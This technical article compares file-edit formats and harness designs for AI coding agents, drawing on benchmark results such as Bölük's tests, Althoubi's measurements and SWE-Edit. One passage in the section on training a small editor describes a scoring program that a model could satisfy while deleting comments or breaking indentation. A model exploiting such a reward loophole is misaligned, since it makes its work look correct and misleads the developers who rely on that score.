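Before writing the edit, the harness recalculates the tag of line 812. If a new import has pushed the comparison down, line 812 is now blank and its tag is c2 instead of b7, so the harness rejects the edit without changing the file. Two hexadecimal characters allow 256 different tags, so an unrelated line passes the check by chance about once in 256 times.

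Tags save little output on a one-line fix but a lot on deletions. To delete a 60-line function with search/replace, the model has to quote about 600 tokens of code, whereas with tags it names only the first and last lines. However, tags lengthen the input. In a similar design by the programmer antirez, a four-character tag takes about 2.5 tokens. Tagging all of `pricing.py` would add about 3,000 tokens to a 12,000-token listing, while tagging only the forty lines around the bug would add 100.

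antirez also considers a single checksum for the whole file, which the model would quote along with plain line numbers. It needs far fewer tokens and lets the model name a range such as 10 to 23. However, any change to the file, even an unrelated one, then blocks the edit. antirez found tagged edits faster and more reliable in everyday use with DeepSeek v4 Flash but did not measure the difference.

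A tag calculated only from a line's content is the same for every closing bracket in the file. Bölük's line numbers tell identical lines apart. The extension *pi-hashline-edit-pro* leaves out the numbers and recalculates a repeated tag until it is unique. But if someone adds another closing bracket higher up, the new bracket can get the tag that an older one had. An edit written before the change would then land on the wrong bracket, unless the harness also checks the file as a whole.

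### Whole functions and blocks

The model can also name a function and write it out in full:

```
replace function order_total in pricing.py with:
def order_total(order):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    total = total - seasonal_discount(order, today())

    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
        total = total * (1 - BULK_DISCOUNT)

    return round(total, 2)
```

The harness parses the file, finds the function and replaces it, so line shifts and whitespace in the old version don't matter. The model writes a complete piece of code, much like the code it saw in training. But it also regenerates seven lines to change one, which risks copying errors, though less than a whole-file rewrite does.

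Two classes in one file often have a method with the same name, so if an edit gives only the method's name, the harness may replace the wrong one. Formats that only insert or replace functions also cannot touch imports, global constants or class attributes, which is why *SWE-Tester* rejected them. If the shop's bug had been a wrong value of `BULK_THRESHOLD` at the top of the file, the model could not have fixed it with such a format. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, deals with both problems by accepting addresses such as `ClassName.methodName` and `field:fieldName`, and it has an operation for small replacements inside a function.

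Cheng and colleagues designed a different version, FuncDiff, in which the model quotes the entire old function and then writes the new one. The harness finds the old text by plain search, without parsing the code. This amounts to search/replace with a function as the smallest unit. If the quoted function occurs twice, the program that prepares the training examples adds neighbouring code until the passage is unique. Imports and other lines outside functions also count as units, so the format can express any edit. Their BlockDiff does the same with smaller units, such as loops and `if` blocks.

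### What happens when the file has moved

Althoubi measured how these anchors behave when the file changes between reading and editing, using 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first specified the correct result, wrote the edit in several formats, and then shifted lines or changed indentation in the file before applying the edit.

| Format | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file disturbed | Silent failure, file disturbed |
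|---|---|---|---|
| Search/replace, exact | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search/replace, whitespace differences ignored | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search/replace, similar text accepted | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, applied by GNU patch | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits by function name hit the wrong function 12.7% of the time even when the file had not changed, because of duplicate names.

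The zeros depend on the harness as well as the format. When Althoubi made the harness take the first match instead of refusing ambiguous ones, exact search/replace also failed silently, in 2.0% of cases. Accepting similar text became much riskier when an edit had several parts, each quoting less text. Of those edits, 39% went to the wrong place. A stricter rule required at least two quoted lines, 90% similarity and a clear lead over the second-best match. It cut silent failures to one in 8,320 trials but applied only about half of the disturbed single-part edits.

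No model wrote these edits, and Althoubi disturbed the files on purpose. The percentages therefore show what each format does once a file has shifted, not how often files shift in practice. An agent working alone on its own copy causes most of the shifts itself.

### Training a small model on each format

Cheng and colleagues compared how well a model can write the formats by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, separately on each one. They then measured the share of problems it solved on the first attempt, averaged over four sets of Python editing and repair tasks.

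| Format | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Line numbers, no context | 14.1% |
| Line numbers, no context, numbered input | 31.1% |
| Line numbers, three context lines | 33.2% |
| Line numbers, three context lines, numbered input | 37.7% |
| Located by text, shortest unique anchor | 45.7% |
| Located by text, at least three context lines | 54.4% |
| BlockDiff | 56.0% |
| FuncDiff | 57.3% |
| Full code | 57.1% |

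The model scored 48.7% before any of this training, so training it to write line numbers made it worse. The program that applied these diffs followed the line numbers without comparing the text, so nearly every patch applied. A code checker found much of the resulting code broken. A program that used the quoted lines to correct the numbers, as GNU patch does, might have saved some of these edits.

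Cheng and colleagues think FuncDiff does better than ordinary text-located diffs because models learned from complete code, so fragments are unnatural for them to write. Their data also support a simpler explanation. The text-located diffs were the only ones that often failed to apply, because the model tended to quote too little text to identify a single location. FuncDiff rarely has this problem because it quotes a whole function. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

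The layout of the change also mattered. The rate fell from 54.4% to 45.1% when the model mixed removed and added lines, marked with minus and plus signs. It was 55.9% when the model wrote the old block before the new one, in search/replace style.

Cheng and colleagues' method, AdaEdit, trains a model to pick the shorter notation. Combined with FuncDiff, it reached 58.0% and cut output by over 30% on long code, though the longest program in the tests had only about 2,100 tokens, compared with 12,000 for `pricing.py`. On the 80 problems with more than 300 tokens of input, FuncDiff with AdaEdit used 26% fewer output tokens than writing full code and solved about as many problems.

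All of these figures come from small models with special training, and the ranking may not hold for large models that learn a format from their instructions. The one test of larger models looked at which format they chose. GPT-5, given a description and a single example, picked the shorter option 56.5% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained seven-billion-parameter model.

### Different formats for different models

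*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on notation alone. Each model was given the old and new code for 1,000 real single-file changes in five programming languages. It only had to write down the difference, so it didn't need to find or fix anything. The table shows how often applying that difference reproduced the new code exactly, ignoring blank lines.

| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search/replace |
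|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 17% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6% | 5% | 28% |

Search/replace works best in nearly every case, but GPT-4.1-nano is the exception. This model, the smallest in its family, wrote usable unified diffs half the time and almost no usable search/replace edits. A harness that offered every model only search/replace would leave it almost unable to edit files.

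Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search/replace is easier because each edit stands alone, whereas a unified diff has to get line numbers, lengths and context right together. The program that applied the diffs ignored line numbers unless it needed them to settle an ambiguity, yet GPT-4.1 did worse when it could leave them out. The researchers guess that writing the numbers helps a model put its changes in order, and that a diff without them looks unfamiliar. They also tried replacing the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, because a model might confuse the signs with code. Most models' scores fell sharply as a result, with GPT-4.1 dropping to 8%.

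The best format for writing a change is not always the best for reading one. When Claude 4 Sonnet had to reconstruct the old code from the new code and a diff, it got 93% right with the ADD and DEL notation and 87% with search/replace. Training also affects which format a model uses. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on V4A, and when the instructions did not describe the unified format, the model used V4A more than half the time.

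The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and they answered without reasoning first or being able to correct their mistakes. An agent that gets an error message can try again, which should narrow the gaps.

### Bölük's test and an attempt to repeat it

Bölük tested whole agents on tasks built from React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. For each task, Bölük planted a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a missing early exit, in a randomly chosen file and generated a description that named the file and the function. Sixteen models attempted 180 tasks three times with each of three edit tools: a patch tool modelled on apply_patch, search/replace and tagged lines. A run counted as a success if the agent restored the original file.

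The patch tool did worst for nearly every model, and tagged lines matched or beat search/replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with tagged lines. Bölük attributes its low patch score to patches that would not apply, which hid what the model could do. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens with tagged lines because it no longer had to retry failed edits.

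The jump from 6.7% shows how badly a model can do with a notation designed for another company's models. It is much weaker evidence that tags are better than search/replace, because the differences there were smaller. For Gemini 3 Flash, tagged lines scored 78.3%, five percentage points above the next best tool. The tasks also exaggerate the importance of the edit tool, because each description nearly states the fix and leaves the model little to do except write it.

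In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin repeated the comparison between search/replace and tagged lines on planted bugs in Python, TypeScript and Rust. Three models had one attempt at each of 20 tasks per language. Overall, search/replace solved 143 of 180 tasks and tagged lines solved 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two formats tied at 48 of 60 in TypeScript, and tagged lines led by 47 to 45 in Rust. The only sizeable gap was in Python, where search/replace solved 50 and tagged lines solved 41. nwyin suspects the cause is Python's meaningful indentation, since a model that never copies the old line has to get the new line's indentation right from memory.

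One important difference between the setups is that, according to nwyin, Bölük's harness sends the model error reports from a program that checks the code after each edit, while nwyin's does not. These reports may help some formats more than others. nwyin also left out patches, and so did not retest Bölük's most striking result. nwyin calls the sample too small for firm conclusions, and the hashline results came from earlier runs. Together, the two tests support avoiding a patch format that the model does not know, but they don't settle the choice between search/replace and tags.

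### Failures of the format and failures of the model

nwyin also looked at why search/replace edits failed. Of 134 attempted edits, 20 did not apply. In about eight, the model had copied line numbers from the listing into its old text. In about eleven, it had quoted text that did not exist in the file. Only one failed because of whitespace, and the looser matching that nwyin had added to the harness never came into play.

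The copied line numbers are a failure of the interface. The harness shows them to the model, and a few lines of code can remove them, as Claude Code's tool does. Several other failures also come from the interface, because a different format or a stricter harness removes them without changing the model. They include miscounted diff headers, edits that land one line off after a shift, marker text that also occurs in the file, and most of Grok Code Fast 1's failures with patches.

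Invented old text is a failure of the model, which was wrong about what the file contained. Tags would have prevented the error message, because the model would not have had to quote anything, but the model would still have been wrong about the file. Bölük argues that a model able to recall an arbitrary tag can probably identify the line it is editing. That is plausible, but recalling a tag is weaker evidence that the model has the surrounding code right. With search/replace, the failed match at least prompts the model to read the file again.

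In nwyin's test, the choice of model affected results more than the choice of edit format. GPT-4.1-mini solved 62% of the tasks with search/replace and 58% with tagged lines, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 90% and 82%.

The model must also choose the right places to edit. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. On tasks with several separate changes, these models solved 25.4% when the researchers marked the correct places and 11.3% when the models had to find the places themselves with search/replace. In `pricing.py`, an agent that corrects `order_total` and never looks at `quote_total` leaves half the bug in place. If the model quotes enough context for a unique match, the harness applies that edit without reporting an error, as it would with any other format.

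## Getting edits applied correctly: training, checks and separate editor models

In Bölük's test, Grok Code Fast 1 solved about ten times as many tasks with tagged lines as with a patch tool. Training is the most likely reason that the best tool differs from model to model. In the last stage of training, a developer has the model attempt coding tasks with a fixed set of tools and rewards successful attempts (reinforcement learning). A model that has been rewarded for many edits in one notation writes that notation reliably, but benefits less from that practice in a harness that uses a different one.

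### The tool a model trained with

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent that runs on models from several companies. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models on string replacement. Models from either company can use either tool, but they use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. Heule and Katz give no figures for the difference.

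Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, arrived at a similar arrangement at Amazon. They built one harness for seven families of models and stocked it with fifteen tools, of which a model typically uses two, one for shell commands and one for editing. The file tools differ by family:

| Models | Tools for working on files |
|---|---|
| Claude, Qwen | One tool that views files, creates them and replaces text |
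| GPT | `apply_patch` |
| Grok | Three separate tools for reading, editing and creating files |

Some of the preferences have little to do with the edit format. Grok 4.20 did badly with the single combined tool and better when the researchers split it into three with the same functions. Line numbers in a listing help most models, but Grok had trouble telling them apart from the text, so the researchers switched them off. Grok also uses several names, such as `lineStart` and `from_line`, for the setting that selects a range of lines, and the harness accepts any name that looks like one end of a range. The inventory records what Gupta and colleagues settled on but does not measure how much worse a model does with the wrong tool. Bölük's test is better evidence of that.

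*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) covers small open models in several harnesses. Across all combinations, the pairing of model and harness explained more of the variation in how much agents edit than either did alone. In a smaller matched subset, the harness explained the most. Some runs never reached an edit. When Nemotron ran in Codex, some replies contained no tool call, and the harness rejected others.

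### Invented fields in Claude's edit calls

Training on one tool may also make a model worse at others. Armin Ronacher, a developer who works on the open-source harness Pi, describes such a case in *Better Models* (July 2026). Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, and each replacement has exactly two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added more. For the discount bug, such a call would contain something like this:

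```
{
  "oldText": "    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:",
  "newText": "    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

Pi rejected these calls because of the extra field and prompted the model to retry. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte, so the edits would have worked without the extra field. The invented field names changed from call to call and included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `cost` and `oldText2`.

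The error never appeared when a fresh request asked for a file edit. It appeared only in longer sessions in which the model had read files, found a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Ronacher could reproduce it only by continuing another user's session, where Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. Older Claude models and the OpenAI Codex models that he tried did not make the mistake. The 20% doesn't estimate how often Pi's users run into the error, because he was looking for a session that showed it.

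Ronacher's explanation is a hypothesis that nobody outside Anthropic can check. He suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very like it. He examined Claude Code's program files and found that its harness tolerates mistakes. It accepts several names for the same field, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken characters and silently drops unknown fields. If a model trains there, an edit with a stray field still succeeds and earns the reward, so nothing discourages the stray field.

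The hypothesis also accounts for the variety of names. Claude Code's edit tool takes a file path, the old text, the new text and one optional field, `replace_all`. A model used to that tool may expect another field after the new text and, because Pi's tool has none, make up a plausible name each time. The hypothesis fits the evidence, but other changes between model versions would fit it too, and the hypothesis doesn't easily explain the effect of removing earlier reasoning. Training two copies of a model, one in a forgiving harness and one in a strict harness, would test it.

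Willison (2026), commenting on Ronacher's post, asks whether independent harnesses should now include several edit tools and pick one to suit the user's model. Some already do. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of thirteen agents, OpenCode chooses between string replacement and `apply_patch` depending on the model, and Aider has thirteen formats for different models. If the user switches models mid-conversation, the new model may imitate earlier calls to tools that it doesn't have. Cursor adds an instruction telling it not to.

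### Constrained decoding

Ronacher got rid of the invented fields by turning on Anthropic's strict mode for tool calls. He infers, without inside knowledge, that this mode uses constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing invalid calls.

At each step of writing a call, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens would keep the call valid. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the software draws from

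p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise

Suppose that in the call above, just after the closing quotation mark of the new text, the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the brace that ends the replacement and 0.2 to a comma, which would begin a third field. Without constraints, one call in five would go wrong by starting that invalid field. Pi's tool allows only two fields and the model has already written both, so the software rules out the comma and the brace gets a probability of 1.

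Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but not its content, so the model can still quote old text that isn't in the file. Anthropic also limits the complexity of tool descriptions in strict mode and rejects requests that exceed the limit, which Ronacher thinks is why Claude Code doesn't use it. He had been sceptical of constrained decoding because it can lower the quality of a model's output, but this bug made him more favourable. For OpenAI's hosted models, a developer can supply a grammar for a tool's entire input. A grammar for V4A could make every patch start and end correctly, but it would not stop the model from misquoting a context line.

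Pi could also have ignored unknown fields, as Claude Code does. Ignoring `requireUnique` is harmless because Pi requires a unique match anyway. Ignoring `oldText2` and `newText2` would also have been harmless in the examples Ronacher shows, where both were empty. But if a model put a second replacement in those fields, the harness would apply only the first replacement and report success.

### Checks before, during and after an edit

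A well-formed call can still be a bad edit, and a harness can check for that at several points. The earliest check is whether the model has read the file. Claude Code refuses edits to unread files. Without that rule, a model might edit a well-known open-source file from memory, perhaps of an older version. But if the harness records only reads made with its own reading tool, it will wrongly reject edits to files the model has printed with a shell command.

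Before applying an edit, a tool can also check whether the file has changed since the agent read it. Claude Code does this by comparing modification times, but saving a file can update its modification time even when the contents stay the same. Comparing hashes of the contents avoids that false alarm.

The harness then has to find where the edit goes, and Gupta and colleagues accept only matches of whole lines. In `pricing.py`, the fragment `total > BULK_THRESHOLD` would also match inside the line `if subtotal > BULK_THRESHOLD:`, so a harness that accepts parts of lines could change the wrong comparison, or both.

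Developers disagree about tolerant matching. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. Google's Gemini CLI uses a language model to repair edits that fail to match, whereas Mistral's Vibe now accepts only exact matches.

In Althoubi's figures for disturbed files, accepting similar text for single edits avoids about 80 retries for every 2.3 misplaced edits. By a rough calculation, that is worthwhile unless a misplaced edit does more than 35 times the harm of a retry. A retry takes a few seconds and perhaps costs a few cents, but a misplaced edit that nobody notices can easily do more than 35 times as much harm. Edits in several parts went to the wrong place far more often, so accepting similar text is clearly not worthwhile for them.

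After a successful edit, Gupta and colleagues' harness returns the change as a unified diff. This gives the model less reason to make another call to reread the file, and it shows the model any unintended change while that change is still easy to undo.

A harness can also check whether the edited file is still valid code, as does the edit tool described in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026). Such a check would catch the doubled `if` line that an outdated line number produces. Catching a misspelled name such as `BULK_TRESHOLD` takes a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it. Neither check would catch the model lowering the threshold from 100 to 99.

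The harness then has to decide what to do with a bad result. SWE-agent undoes an edit that breaks the syntax, and Yang and colleagues measured the effect of that rule. But a model may deliberately leave a function broken between two edits, and undoing the first forces it to make the whole change at once. Type checkers cause a similar problem, because after one file changes they report errors in every caller that the model was about to update. In late 2024, Cursor reported such errors to the agent after every edit. Heule and Katz write that most guardrails from that time are now gone because models have become better at finding the information they need.

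### What the model learns from a failed edit

A message such as "edit failed" leaves the model to guess what went wrong, but the model can act at once on a message explaining that the old text occurs on lines 812 and 1040, that the file is unchanged and that the model should quote more lines. The failed call and its error message still stay in the history, however, and accumulated mistakes make the model's later decisions worse. Heule and Katz call this "context rot". Cursor treats any error that it cannot classify as a bug in the harness, and it compares errors of the expected kinds with the normal rate for each tool and each model. In 2026 its developers raised the reliability of all tool calls to at least 99%, and often 99.9%. Over 100 calls, the chance of at least one failure is 63% at 99% reliability and 10% at 99.9%.

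A false error message is worse than a vague one. Gupta and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, resolved 42% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness, although OpenAI had reported 62%. The model sometimes misplaced a formatting marker, and the software serving the model turned it into part of a tool's name. In one run, the model tried to read part of a file, and the harness returned an error saying that the tool name was invalid. The model could not see the stray marker, so it concluded that it had used the tool wrongly, failed again and gave up on reading those lines.

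The researchers changed the server so that it reports a corrupted reply as a temporary fault. The harness discards the reply and asks the model again, so the failure never enters the history. With this fix, the model resolved 64.6% of the tasks. The mistakes affected all tool calls, not only edits, and suggest a rule for both. The harness should tell the model when it has misquoted a line, but repeat the request without reporting an error when the surrounding software has garbled the call.

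### SWE-Edit: a viewer, a main agent and an editor

A harness can also have a separate model write the edits, so the main model doesn't have to follow an edit format. In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the main agent, GPT-5, investigates the bug and decides on the fix, while a viewer and an editor, both running the smaller GPT-5-mini, read and change files. To see code, the main agent sends the viewer a file name and a question. The viewer reads the file and replies with line ranges, and the harness shows the main agent only those lines. To change a file, the main agent describes the change in ordinary language, and the editor reads the file and writes either a search/replace edit or a complete new version.

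For the discount bug, the main agent might ask where `pricing.py` compares an order with the discount threshold and get about ten lines back. It would then write: "In `order_total`, apply the discount when the total equals the threshold." The viewer and the editor would each read the whole 12,000-token file, but those tokens would never enter the main agent's history.

The comparison harness had a shell and Anthropic's string-replacement tool. Zhang and colleagues ran each set-up three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

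| Set-up | Resolve rate | Cost of 500 tasks | Edits without format errors | File views per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 69.9% ± 0.6 | $243.70 | 93.4% | 5.8 |
| Viewer only | 70.3% ± 1.6 | $225.00 | 94.3% | 4.3 |
| Editor only | 71.3% ± 0.2 | $268.30 | 96.1% | 7.8 |
| Viewer and editor | 72.0% ± 0.0 | $200.10 | 96.9% | 7.5 |

With both helpers, the resolve rate rose by 2.1 points and the cost fell by 17.9%. The editor alone made runs more expensive, because the main agent looked at more files before describing a change. The viewer made it cheap to read those extra files. On average, it returned 40% of the material the main agent asked about, and the main agent's full-price input fell from 277,000 to 181,000 tokens per task. The two helpers accounted for about $20 of the $200.

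The gain in resolve rate is probably real, even with only three runs. Pooling the four standard deviations gives about 0.9 points for a single run, so the gain is roughly three standard errors. The 0.4-point difference from the viewer alone is well within the noise.

A viewer can also leave out something important, though the main agent can always ask again. In a separate test on 50 edits, the viewer returned 93.8% of the lines involved in the correct change, compared with 53.7% for keyword search and 86.8% for a search based on similarity of meaning.

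Zhang and colleagues then replaced GPT-5 with three other models and kept the helpers. These runs covered 100 tasks, twice each.

| Main model | Resolve rate, ordinary tools | Resolve rate, SWE-Edit | Edits without format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 56.7% | 59.4% | 75.6% → 93.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 58.8% | 62.9% | 82.0% → 94.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 79.6% → 95.9% |

Edit success rose sharply for all three models. Their resolve rates also rose, but only by two to four tasks in a hundred, which is too small a gain to be sure of for any one model. The averages are not whole or half percentages, as they would be after two complete runs of 100 tasks, so some attempts are probably missing from the count.

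### Training a small model as the editor

Applying edits is a narrow enough task that a small model might learn it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 2,800 changes from GitHub pull requests. GPT-4.1 had written an instruction for each change. The model made eight attempts at each instruction, choosing each time whether to replace text or rewrite the file. Training reinforced the attempts that matched the real change.

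On 500 changes held back from training, the share of well-formed edits rose from 76.8% to 90.4%, and the share that GPT-4.1 judged correct rose from 56.0% to 68.4%. With this model as the editor in SWE-Edit, the share of edits without format errors rose from 68.6% to 81.1%, and the resolve rate rose from 68.5% to 69.9%, about the same as with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5 with ordinary tools and no editor also reached 69.9%, so the small editor solved no additional tasks, but the main agent's own costs were 11% lower.

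Learning when to rewrite contributed little of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version to use only search/replace, and 80.2% of its edits had no format errors, less than a point below the version that could choose. Having the choice raised the resolve rate by half a point and cut the main agent's costs by 12%.

Before comparing an attempt with the real change, the scoring program removes all comments and reduces every stretch of whitespace to a single space. An edit can therefore still earn the full reward if it deletes the file's comments or gets the indentation wrong, even though wrong indentation can change what a Python program does or stop it from running.

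### Letting the harness put functions in place

In a simpler approach, the model writes the corrected code and the harness inserts it. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested this on long files in R, a language for statistics. Seven models were each given artificial scripts with a few planted flaws and had to make a list of requested changes in a single reply. Eighteen of the scripts had more than 100 lines, and the longest had over 1,000. Lamberti ran each combination thirteen times.

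In the main experiment, the models had to answer with search/replace edits on these long scripts. But Llama 3.1 8B wrote malformed markers in 401 of 468 runs, and Gemma 3 27B returned the whole script every time. In another experiment on the same scripts, each model returned only the complete functions it had corrected, and the harness swapped them in by name.

Lamberti's main question, though, was whether it helps to attach each requested change to a line and quote the code there, as reviewers do, instead of giving a plain list. With quoted code, Llama 3.1 was correct in 8.5% of runs with search/replace and nearly all runs with function patches, while Gemma 3 went from none to nearly all. With the plain list, both still failed most of the time even with function patches, and their failure rates were at least 63 percentage points higher than with quoted code. These models therefore also had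 trouble finding the right function, which their failures with search/replace had hidden. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were correct in every run with function patches, but they had hardly ever failed with search/replace either.

Lamberti calls the experiment exploratory. The scripts consist of top-level named functions, which suits the method. The harness also distorted the first results in two ways. The software for the local models kept only 4,096 tokens, so on the longest scripts the models never received the instructions or most of the code. Lamberti repeated 4,836 runs in October 2026 to correct this, and the figures here come from the corrected data. The scoring program read only the first block of code in a reply, but Sonnet often put each edit in its own block, so the later edits were ignored.

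Another part of the study is relevant to separate editors such as SWE-Edit's, which have to rely on the instruction they receive. Lamberti moved each quoted line about five lines down but left the comment's wording unchanged, so it still described the right fix. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B fell from 93.6% correct to zero, mostly because it followed the quoted line. Opus stayed correct but wrote 374% more tokens. Similar errors are likely when a main agent points its editor to the wrong place, at least if the editor is a small model.

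### How many more tasks better editing solves

SWE-Edit offers a fairly clean way to estimate this, because Zhang and colleagues tried five editors with the same main agent, viewer and tasks.

| Editor | Edits without format errors | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 81.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 72.4% |

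From the first row to the last, edit success rises by 28.9 points and the resolve rate by 3.9, or about one point for every seven. At that rate, an editor that never made a format error would have a resolve rate only 0.4 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. The editors with higher edit success also made better changes, so even this estimate overstates the value of correct formatting. GPT-4.1 judged 56.0% of the untrained Qwen model's edits correct and 77.5% of GPT-5-mini's.

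The effect is small because an agent can try again. If 31% of edits fail and the failures are independent, three in a row fail about 3% of the time. Most unresolved tasks fail for another reason, such as a wrong diagnosis. Failed edits have a clearer effect on cost. The main agent cost $231.70 with the untrained Qwen editor and $179.60 with GPT-5-mini.

Much larger gains come from fixing problems that retrying can't solve. Grok Code Fast 1 could rarely write a patch that applied, Gemma 3 never produced a search/replace edit on a long script, and gpt-oss-120b received false reports about its own calls. Fixing these problems raised the models' scores by between 22 and nearly 100 points, on very different tests.

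GPT-5 was the main agent in most of the SWE-Edit runs, and stronger models have less to gain from better edit tools. Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of SWE-bench Verified without an edit tool, so adding one could raise its score there by at most three points.

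## Working through the shell: searching, reading and running commands

Without an edit tool, Claude Opus 5 had to do all its searching, reading and editing with typed commands. For the discount bug, four of them take an agent from the issue to the patch:

```
grep -rn "discount" --include="*.py" .
sed -n '791,830p' pricing.py
sed -i '812s/total > BULK/total >= BULK/' pricing.py
git diff
```

They search the project's Python files, print forty lines of `pricing.py`, replace the text on line 812 and print the patch.

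The same tool can run any other check, such as whether rounding leaves an order of many small items just short of €100. The command `python -c "print(sum([0.1] * 1000) >= 100)"` prints `False` under Python 3.11 and `True` under Python 3.12, whose `sum` function corrects for rounding errors.

An agent that edits with `sed` gives up the checks that an edit tool makes. If a new import has pushed the comparison down to line 813, the `sed` command finds no match on line 812 and exits successfully without printing anything. Without the line number, it would change every matching line in the file, including the one in `quote_total` and any line that compares a `subtotal`. The agent notices either mistake only if it looks at the patch afterwards.

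### mini-SWE-agent, the simplest design

mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent. Its agent loop takes about 100 lines of Python. As Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, points out, the harness can pick the command out of the text of the model's reply, so the model doesn't need a tool-calling interface. It also has no fields to invent, as Claude did with Pi's edit tool.

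The harness never shortens or rearranges the conversation. mini-SWE-agent's project page, *Mini SWE Agent*, recommends this for debugging and training, because the record of a run is exactly what the model saw. Leaving the conversation unchanged also suits prompt caching, which works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. The disadvantage is that a long output stays in the conversation until the run ends.

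Each command runs in a new process that ends with the command, so file changes last but changes to the shell, such as its current folder, are lost. If the model sends `cd tests` and then `pytest test_pricing.py` in a second call, the second command starts in the project's main folder and doesn't find the file. The model has to combine them in one call, as `cd tests && pytest test_pricing.py`.

With this design, mini-SWE-agent scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and its developers now recommend it over SWE-agent for most purposes. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models in the same minimal harness, in a ranking called Bash Only (Bash is a common shell).

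### Sessions, time limits and long output

Instead of starting a fresh process for each command, the harness can keep one shell open and type each command into it. In this persistent session, the current folder, variables and loaded data carry over from call to call. This matters most for computation, where an agent may take a minute to load a table and then run twenty queries on it. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, gave their agents a persistent session for Python and Bash because they expected that, without one, most of the savings from running code would disappear.

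A persistent session can also break. If the model forgets a closing quotation mark, the shell waits for more text and treats the next command as part of the quotation. Running `exit` closes the session. The harness has to detect where each command's output ends, usually by having the shell print a marker after each command. mini-SWE-agent's developers consider running each command in its own process a big gain in stability. It also lets them move the agent into a container, an isolated system on the same machine, by changing only the function that starts a command.

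Either design needs a time limit, because a command may never finish. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that stops a command after 120 seconds unless the model has asked for more, up to 600. It returns whatever the command had printed by then, with a note that time ran out, so the model can still see which test a run was stuck on. If the model makes the same call five times, the harness reminds it to try something else, and after eight identical failures it ends the run.

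Programs that wait for input often run into the time limit. `pip uninstall` asks for confirmation, and `git commit` without a message opens a text editor. A harness that only collects output cannot respond, so the program may wait until the harness stops it. The model can avoid most of these cases with options such as `-y`, which answers yes in advance, or `-m`, which supplies the message. The harness can also attach an empty input, so that a program that prompts for an answer immediately reaches the end of input and usually quits with an error. Some harnesses instead let the model send keystrokes to a running program, which makes an interactive debugger usable, but each exchange requires another call.

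Background processes cause a less obvious problem. To check the discount in the finished shop, an agent might start the shop's web server and request a page. The server runs until someone stops it. Adding `&` to the command tells the shell to carry on without waiting, but the server still holds the output channel open, and a harness that reads until the channel closes will wait anyway. The model has to send the output to a file as well:

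```
python server.py > server.log 2>&1 &
```

If the harness kills only the shell that started a server, the server can keep running and hold its network port, so the next attempt to start it fails. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore put each agent and everything it starts into one process group, and kill the whole group when a run exceeds its one-hour limit.

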